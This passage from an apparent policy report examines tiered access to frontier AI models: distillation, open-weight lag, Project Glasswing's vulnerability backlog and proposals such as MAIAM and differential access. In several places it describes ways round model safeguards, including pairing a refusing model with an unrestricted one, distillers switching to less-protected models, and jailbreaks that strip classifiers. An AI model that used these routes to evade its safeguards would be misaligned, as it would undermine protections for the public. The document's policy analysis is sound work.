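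The American agencies suggest going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil a training set, and the distiller might not notice for months. But a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it, and so couldn't appeal. Developers would treat such customers better by sending their requests to a weaker model and telling them so, as Anthropic does for biology.

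Safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It says Z.ai's researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A strict developer can protect abilities unique to its own model, but a distiller can extract shared abilities from whichever model is least protected. Tightening safeguards on every model has a commercial cost. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have had mixed success against misuse and must trade prevention off against easy access to their products.

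### Combining models, and the marginal-risk test

Someone who uses a restricted model can also use other models with it. In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues showed that people could combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't, and complete harmful tasks that neither model could complete alone.

When a user combines a restricted model with a second model, the restricted model's developer may see nothing suspicious, because that model's part of the work can be harmless. The developer can't monitor the second model at all if it runs on the user's own computer. Any assessment of a tier must therefore consider everything else its users can reach, including open-weight models, search engines and other companies' products.

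Let V be a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a given set of resources. If E is everything the person can already use and T is the new tier, then the tier's marginal risk is:

V(E and T) − V(E)

Suppose a person has a 20% chance of completing a harmful task with existing tools, a 10% chance with the new tier alone and a 50% chance with both. If tested alone, the tier would look weaker than existing tools, but it adds 30 percentage points to the person's chance. Another tier might give a 50% chance by itself but add nothing if existing tools already provide the same help. Testing a model in isolation can therefore make a tier look safer or more dangerous than it is. An uplift study measures the added risk more accurately if all participants can use current open-weight models and only one group also gets the new tier.

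In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing the risks of publishing weights with those of closed models and existing technologies. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting publication at that time. It advised the government to keep gathering and evaluating evidence, and to be ready to act if the risks grew.

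That was a reasonable conclusion for the models of 2024, but the test can mislead when people apply it to one release at a time. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous release, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses for its novel weapons threshold, shows the total increase.

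### American policy since the NTIA report

The NTIA wrote its report under President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Federal policy has since been fairly friendly to American open-weight models. The administration has reportedly exempted them from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The White House also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

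The exemption for open-weight models is strange if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes. In June 2026 the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models, which the company could withdraw and later restore. A published model can't be withdrawn, so reviewing it before release matters more. The exemption is partly defensible because American open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones and may add little to what people can already do. But that only justifies reviewing weak models quickly, and doesn't justify exempting strong ones.

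The US government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. ASIS International describes a memo in which the White House official Michael Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns and deliberately removing security measures from the resulting models. Uren found the proposed response weak because it consisted largely of sharing information, developing good practice and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Zhou describes a policy that relies on technical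 defences, bans on government purchases and competition from American models.

A stricter policy would face practical and legal limits. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once they publish weights. Anthropic thinks advanced chips are one such chokepoint, because both ordinary training and large-scale distillation need them. Licensing the publication of weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

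### What people gain from open weights

The case for open weights is strong, and some of it follows from the same loss of control that makes them risky.

A hospital can keep patients' records private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, while users of a hosted model have to trust the host. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all fed conversations that users had with the companies' models into Claude, and Anthropic found names, email addresses, company data and working passwords in them. Many of the conversations came through routing services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use. Anyone who had downloaded one of these companies' open models and run it privately would have avoided this exposure. Even honest monitoring reduces privacy, since Anthropic could describe some of these conversations in a public report only because it had looked at them.

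Researchers also need weights to examine a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. A hosted model may change or disappear before anyone can check a result. Safety research benefits too. For instance, because developers had published the weights of their biological models, Wei and colleagues could test whether fine-tuning restored filtered knowledge.

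Companies and governments care about not depending on a few suppliers. The export controls of June 2026 were meant to keep foreigners from using two models, but they cut off everyone until the end of the month. Nobody could have cut off a model already on a customer's own machines. For a country without a leading AI company, hosted access depends on foreign firms and the governments that regulate them. France's Mistral presents its open-weight models partly as a way to gain AI sovereignty. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty and whether anyone could implement one.

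Open weights also serve people whom trusted access programmes exclude, such as independent exploit developers who can't apply for the tiers that cover their work. People who have the weights can adapt a model to a language with few speakers or an unusual profession without asking permission.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site for sharing software, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They acknowledge that few studies measure the effect of advanced open-weight models, so they rely on comparisons with open science and open-source software.

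For most models, these benefits easily justify publishing the weights. Withholding them makes sense when the developer can name a serious danger that the model would increase, and that danger outweighs what hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose.

### Tiers for releasing weights

Özcan and colleagues want developers to base how openly they release each model on how safe they can show it to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, without receiving the weights. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help set the thresholds.

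Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. If each approved laboratory independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, through theft or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 20 laboratories and 87% with 200. A developer can close a stolen account, but a single leaked file puts the model in the open tier permanently. Verified downloads therefore suit models whose full release would be unfortunate but tolerable. Locks built into the weights might eventually change this, but nobody has shown that they work in large models.

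Sandboxes are safer, and they support a good deal of research if they let people inspect and alter the model's internals. They offer much less privacy and independence, because someone else still runs the computers.

"Demonstrated safety" is also hard to meet because tests can seldom rule out a danger. A strict reading would stop almost every advanced release, while a loose one would let developers treat a few failed attacks as proof of safety. The evidence required should probably depend on the marginal risk, and be much stronger for a model that would be the most capable open one in a dangerous field than for one that only matches its rivals. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

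The proposal also requires developers to agree on standards. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Their example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as a potential weapons risk. DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, although these don't measure that risk.

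### Limits on fine-tuning access

Many customers want to adapt a model but don't need its weights. The developer can train a private version for them on its own servers, where it can test, monitor and delete that version.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer hosts the model and the training data is harmless. Checking the customer's training data catches only obviously dangerous material, so the developer should also test each new version before the customer can use it, and compare its refusals with those of the original. The developer should keep using classifiers that run outside the model, since the customer's training doesn't change them. A developer could reserve fine-tuning of its strongest models for verified organisations and let everyone else fine-tune weaker ones.

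These limits barely affect most customers. A retailer that wants product descriptions in its own style will hardly notice a safety test that takes an extra hour. Researchers who study how fine-tuning breaks safeguards would deliberately produce models that fail the test, so they would need an exemption or an open-weight model. Hosted fine-tuning also requires customers to send their training data to the developer, so it doesn't help a hospital that has to keep its records on site.

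## How long a restriction lasts before equivalents spread

A dangerous capability can spread even if nobody copies or distills the model that first had it, because other developers eventually build models that are just as good. Once one of them publishes its weights or sells access without safeguards, restricting the original model achieves little. The sixth condition for feasibility is that this doesn't happen too soon.

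### Why abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two equations:

b = h(i)

p = a(b)

A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware prices, represented by the function h, determine how many operations b the money buys. Algorithms, represented by the function a, determine the performance p of the resulting model. Both functions improve over time, so p rises even if spending stays the same.

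This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvement also means that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leaders as well (the performance effect). Developers with larger budgets reach a dangerous ability first, and by the time those with smaller budgets reach it, the leaders have moved well beyond it.

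The leaders have also been raising their budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover most new dangerous abilities first. This helps tiered access, because a few companies can restrict those abilities while everyone else prepares. But the time to prepare is limited, because any given ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, however far ahead the leaders are.

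### The cost of catching up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If the compute needed falls g-fold each year, a k-fold fall takes log k / log g years. With g = 6, a tenfold fall takes about 15 months and a hundredfold fall about 31 months.

Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold, and adds that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

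| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute falls tenfold in | Compute falls a hundredfold in | Cost falls tenfold in, with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 80 months | 29 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months | 13 months |

A training run that costs $100 million today might cost $10 million in a little over one year or nearly two and a half.

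The arithmetic leaves out several things that slow followers down. They need suitable training data, which may be scarce for a specialised dangerous capability, and engineers who can manage a large training run. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies have become reluctant to publish their algorithmic advances, so these reach other developers late, through leaks, people changing jobs or independent discovery. But followers can save some of the work by distilling a leader's model, or avoid the cost of training by downloading published weights.

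Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's general index after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Even under the sixfold estimate, the wait would have been about 16 months. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may have saved compute through distillation, but the comparison suggests that a well-funded follower can catch up much faster than the table indicates.

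### The lag of open-weight models

Most people who want an unrestricted model will download one instead of training it, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a more useful measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

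Other measures produce different estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates for several abilities, including Barry's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks separately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some with questions that only their creators can see.

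| What the tests measure | Lag of leading open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for the best model | AISI |
| Combined hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
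| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most for judging the other rows, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar work than their published scores suggest.

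It is unclear whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, but AISI found a lag of 4 to 5 months on its short hacking tasks, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for general ability. The hacking lag seems to have shrunk, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

An open-weight equivalent may also be cheaper to use than the restricted model. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A single person may then be able to afford to use a capability at a scale that only a well-funded criminal group could afford before.

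### From Mythos Preview to an open equivalent

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how long a lead in a dangerous ability lasts. On April 7, 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, many of them in power, water and health care. It predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic had limited access to models this capable to selected organisations for nine weeks. After the release, restricting the model's hacking skills depended on classifiers and user vetting.

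In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result means little because Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That corresponds to January or February, before Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 probably hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview.

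Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Moonshot published its weights on November 4, after filtering out some hacking material, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The comparison used simulated networks, and AISI's simulations have lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. An open-weight equivalent probably took just under seven months to appear. Anthropic's forecast had pointed to December at the earliest, but it was about many companies, not just one.

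Seven months is shorter than earlier trends implied. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight models had followed that trend with their usual lag of four to seven months, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match it. The estimate of Mythos Preview's lead has a wide margin of error, so the shorter gap is only weak evidence that followers are speeding up. It does show that an unusually large jump by one company doesn't guarantee a longer lead than usual.

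### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic wanted to use the interval to repair software before attackers got similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

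Some of these discoveries probably didn't require Mythos Preview. The 21 organisations Epoch AI examined recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 level, but the project had also sharply increased spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Other AI tools had already searched curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in it. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

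Fixing flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
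| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws that had been patched doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every patch they released. At the rate they were releasing patches, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

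The true backlog is hard to estimate. Anthropic doesn't know about every patch, and 3,225 of the reports had not gone through an outside review, so some describe flaws that don't exist. But the table omits many real flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and only 1,862 externally reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined most of its almost 38,000 candidates.

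Critics doubt even the reported successes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but he used Anthropic's own records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its results. The company has a good reason to do so while a flaw remains unpatched, but outsiders must then rely on totals that don't match.

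Companies that repair their own code did better than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. So the shortage of people to check and repair code limited the value of the interval more than limited access to Mythos Preview did. Funding maintainers might have achieved more than admitting another hundred organisations to the programme.

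The most durable gains may come from changing how software works. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a type of attack that researchers had used to escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had redesigned the browser to block all attacks of this type instead of fixing each case. Mythos Preview's attempts to get around Firefox's layered defences failed. A change like this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, so it remains useful after attackers get better models.

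### The gap between a patch and an update

A patch protects people only after they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks for 8 of them without human help. It also built working attacks for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

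Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers customarily wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, so that people have time to update. That wait protects users much less if a model can work out the details from the patch.

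A patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes, so repairing thousands of flaws during a restriction gives them thousands of hints. This is still better than leaving the flaws for attackers to find, but for the delay to be useful, the developer has to allow time to install the patches as well as write them. A browser that updates itself may need days, while a hospital may have to test each update on equipment that it can't easily switch off.

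### When a delay helps

The value of a delay depends on how quickly people can build defences. If defenders remove half of the remaining exposure every h months, the share left after a delay of d months is:

2^(−d/h)

A six-month delay leaves 12.5% of the original exposure if exposure halves every two months, and 93% if it halves every five years. Real defences don't improve this smoothly, but the comparison shows why the same delay can be very useful against one danger and nearly useless against another.

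Much of cybersecurity is closer to the first case. Defenders can use the restricted model to find flaws, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. Pilz and colleagues also point out that after weaker models spread, leading developers can keep using their better ones to defend against them. But some defenders are much slower than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

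Biology is probably closer to the second case. People can know that a model helps design dangerous viruses without knowing how to make a vaccine, and a vaccine that works in the laboratory still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defenders' access to a better model is therefore less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity.

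A delay postpones the danger even when defences improve slowly. If an unrestricted model added a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, a six-month delay would avoid about half a percentage point of risk, which could easily justify the delay. Once the model spread, the yearly risk would be as high as it would have been without the delay, unless defences had improved in the meantime.

Waiting also harms defenders who don't have access. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. A long restriction is easier to justify for the most dangerous parts of virology, where few people legitimately need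 the ability, than for cybersecurity, where almost every company has software to protect.

### Different intervals for different abilities

A general-purpose model has abilities that call for different delays, from perhaps a few months for finding flaws to years for growing dangerous viruses. Most of its other abilities need no delay.

Restrictions also last longer for some abilities than for others, because followers don't catch up in everything at once. They may be particularly short-lived where narrow models can do the same work. Pilz and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A restriction on a frontier model's protein skills could therefore fail long before any rival matched the model overall.

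A developer that hosts its model can set a separate schedule for easing restrictions on each ability. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August and expanded its access tiers for security professionals in October, without changing when the public could use the model for everything else.

A developer that publishes a model's weights releases every capability it hasn't removed at the same time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then have to install the patch. The delay was therefore too short for most defenders to prepare. If the model had also given substantial help with biological weapons, even a two-year delay might have been too short.

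## Proposals for graduated restriction, and who would set the tiers

A developer can restrict access to a model's hacking skills for a few months and to its virology skills for years, but someone has to choose those periods and decide who gets an exception. Developers have mostly made these decisions themselves. Several proposals would bind them to published rules or let regulators decide instead, and in June 2026 the US government took over some of these decisions at very short notice.

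### Rules that developers write for themselves

The large developers test their own models, compare the results with thresholds they wrote, and set the conditions for verified users. This is fast, and the company that trained a new model knows it best. But in 2024 Kembery and Reed gave several reasons to expect developers to make poor decisions. There was little evidence on how much risk each form of access added for each group of users. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. A company might also prefer the form of access that attracts the most paying customers, even if it helps malicious users too.

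OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed conditions for their trusted access programmes, which partly addresses the complaint about criteria. The conflict of interest remains because both companies can change those conditions.

Kembery and Reed propose a Responsible Access Policy, in which a company commits in advance to a procedure. The company would assess what each group of users could do with each form of access, then fill in an access assessment matrix of groups against forms. It would also state what evidence would lead it to extend or withdraw access. The table shows part of a possible matrix for a model with strong virology skills (the entries are invented).

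| | Chat | Fine-tuning through an API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes, with biology safeguards | No | No |
| Verified virology laboratory | Yes, with looser safeguards | Yes, if each new version passes tests | No |
| Government safety institute | Yes, without safeguards | Yes | Perhaps, on secure computers |

A real matrix could be much bigger. Five forms of access, six groups and eight dangerous subjects make 240 combinations, compared with 30 for a narrow model with one dangerous subject. Many of the 240 would be easy to decide. For example, if virology is reason enough to keep the weights from the public, the company doesn't need to consider the other seven subjects.

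Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest first giving a group access through a closely monitored API to see how people use the model. They want companies to be most careful with weights, because companies can't take them back once released. They acknowledge that withdrawing other forms of access can also hurt people. A business that has built a product on a fine-tuning service would be one example.

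Publishing the procedure would let outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules, but it wouldn't stop the company from writing lenient ones.

### Two legal classes in Europe

The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and more on developers of models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. Neither set of duties limits who may use a model, so a developer that meets them could give a hospital and an anonymous account holder the same access.

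*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the non-profit The Future Society, proposed three tiers of requirements while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The lowest tier covered generative AI systems, which had more than 400 providers. The middle tier covered Type-I general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, and the top tier covered cutting-edge Type-II models, with about 10. Six companies provided both types of model, so the top two tiers covered only about 18 companies. Type-II models would have to meet every requirement, Type-I models fewer, and generative AI systems the fewest.

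The Future Society based its tiers on how general a model's capabilities were, because it thought generality predicted risk quite well. It proposed estimating generality from training compute until a better measure appeared. General ability is linked to hazardous knowledge, which partly supports this approach. But the approach would put a specialised model with one dangerous skill in too low a tier, and it doesn't help decide which users should have access to that skill.

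Regulating 18 companies is much easier than checking millions of users. The Act's classes mainly require someone to measure models, and they still work if a criminal buys a stolen account. The law also sets out what the regulator may ask for, so companies can look it up. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the EU's AI Office can request documents from developers and evaluate their models, with independent experts if it wishes.

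### Giving defenders priority

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed tiers specifically for cybersecurity in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* calls the idea differential access, because defenders should get more help from AI than attackers do. It describes three approaches:

| Approach | Capabilities | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Everyone, with active efforts to get important defenders to use them |
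| Manage Access | Medium risk | A controlled group, with priority for certain defenders |
| Deny by Default | Higher risk | Selected defenders only |

The more dangerous a capability is, the further access moves towards Deny by Default, where the developer chooses which defenders get access based on their role and security maturity. Even the strictest approach should leave some defenders with access, so that they can prepare for attackers who later get something similar. Project Glasswing started close to Deny by Default.

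IAPS wrote the scheme for developers. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives government a supporting role that includes evaluating models' cyber capabilities. In their 2026 memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt go further and ask for a federal programme, because they consider Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent too limited in scope. Researchers who worked on the IAPS report also complained in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that most need it. The unpatched flaws in open-source software suggest the researchers were right.

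Differential access suits hacking better than the design of viruses, where having the same model does much less for defenders.

### Three tiers for regulators to run

A broader proposal comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They argue that existing frameworks and laws mostly tell developers what to do as capability rises, and leave open who may have that capability. Their answer is three tiers, each named after a purpose:

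| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Users who meet registration and identity rules, which tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | High-consequence work, in fields such as defence, aviation and finance | Vetted organisations, with full logging | Not public |

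An assessor would rate a system on four axes:

1. **Capability**, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities.
2. **Autonomy**, on a scale from 0 (the system only answers prompts) to 4 (it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment).
3. **Domain consequence**, which is higher for systems used in fields such as biological design or power grids.
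4. **Usage and safety**, based on the developer's declared purpose and the evidence that the system is safe.

Each axis points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest one:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. On the autonomy axis, Level 3 covers systems that work for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions. A Level 3 rating pushes a system towards Tier 3 even when its capability alone would indicate Tier 2. This may be stricter than it looks, because many ordinary coding agents arguably qualify as Level 3 already.

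Toh and Jain also define a limit on how widely a system may be available:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B is the maximum breadth permitted. It never increases as the system's capability, its autonomy or the stakes of its domain rise, and it never decreases as demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at a separate capability ceiling, above which, under the proposal, nobody should build or deploy a system.

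The formula shows whether access should widen or narrow but not by how much, because nobody has agreed on units for its variables. The fourth variable, S, combines a declared military purpose, which should raise a system's tier, with a good safety record, which should widen access to it. A regulator would have to separate the two.

Toh and Jain would give tier decisions to national AI safety institutes and an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical protocols. They consider letting developers assign their own tiers fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. An independent body could certify tiers from published evaluations and audit what developers declare, but it would need the deep access that outside evaluators rarely get now.

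### One strong ability in a broad model

The highest-axis rule is simple, but it treats broad models harshly. Suppose an assessor would put a model in Tier 1 for translation and tutoring and in Tier 2 for writing business software, but in Tier 3 for exploiting software flaws. The capability axis has to reflect the most dangerous of these, so T_C is 3. If autonomy points to Tier 2 and the remaining axes to Tier 1, the result is:

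T = max{3, 2, 1, 1} = 3

Without the hacking ability, T_C and T would both be 2. That ability alone moves the whole model into Tier 3, so a charity that wants to translate leaflets has to qualify as a vetted organisation or use another model. Toh and Jain reply that a small model is enough for most learning. That is probably true of learning, but a small company without access to the larger model would be at a disadvantage against a vetted rival.

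A model that covers more fields is more likely to end up in Tier 3. If a model has a 10% chance of reaching Tier 3 in each of ten fields, and the chances are independent, it has a 65% chance of reaching it in at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that works in only one of the fields has a 10% chance.

At launch, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, with exceptional results in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research. A strict reading of the rule would put the model in Tier 3, and individual subscribers would lose access to it. Anthropic instead offered it to the public and used classifiers to restrict its use for hacking and biology.

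MAIAM could rate a model together with its classifiers, which would put Fable 5 in a lower tier than the less restricted Mythos 5. But if someone showed that a system's safeguards could be removed, Toh and Jain would give it the narrowest access in its tier or provisionally move it up a tier. One convincing jailbreak could then cause everyone to lose the use of the model for translation and tutoring as well as for hacking.

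A better rule for broad models would assign a tier to each function if the developer can separate the functions, and apply the highest tier to the whole model only if the developer can't. The highest tier is right for published weights, because anyone who downloads them gets every function.

The proposals differ in which of the six feasibility conditions they need most:

| Proposal | What it sorts | What leads to a higher tier | Who decides | Conditions it relies on most |
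|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tiers | Models, functions and users | Test results for models, identity and need for users | Developer | All six, though the checks on requests and users can partly replace each other |
| EU AI Act | Models | Systemic risk, which the law presumes above a compute threshold | Law and regulator | Measurement |
| Kembery and Reed's matrix | Combinations of users and access | Evidence that the combination is safe enough | Developer, under advance commitments | Measurement, telling users apart, containing reuse |
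| IAPS's differential access | Cyber capabilities and defenders | Riskier capabilities, more suitable defenders | Developer, with government support | Measurement, telling users apart, enough time before equivalents spread |
| Toh and Jain's MAIAM | Whole systems and their users | The highest of four axes | Independent or national body | Measurement, telling users apart, containing reuse, enough time before equivalents spread |

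MAIAM does not need reliable filters because it restricts the whole system, but its users lose harmless functions as a result. Toh and Jain also accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it.

### The US government chooses customers

American officials became worried about hacking by AI in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington he had created a cyber weapon, a claim Sacks thought had some truth to it.

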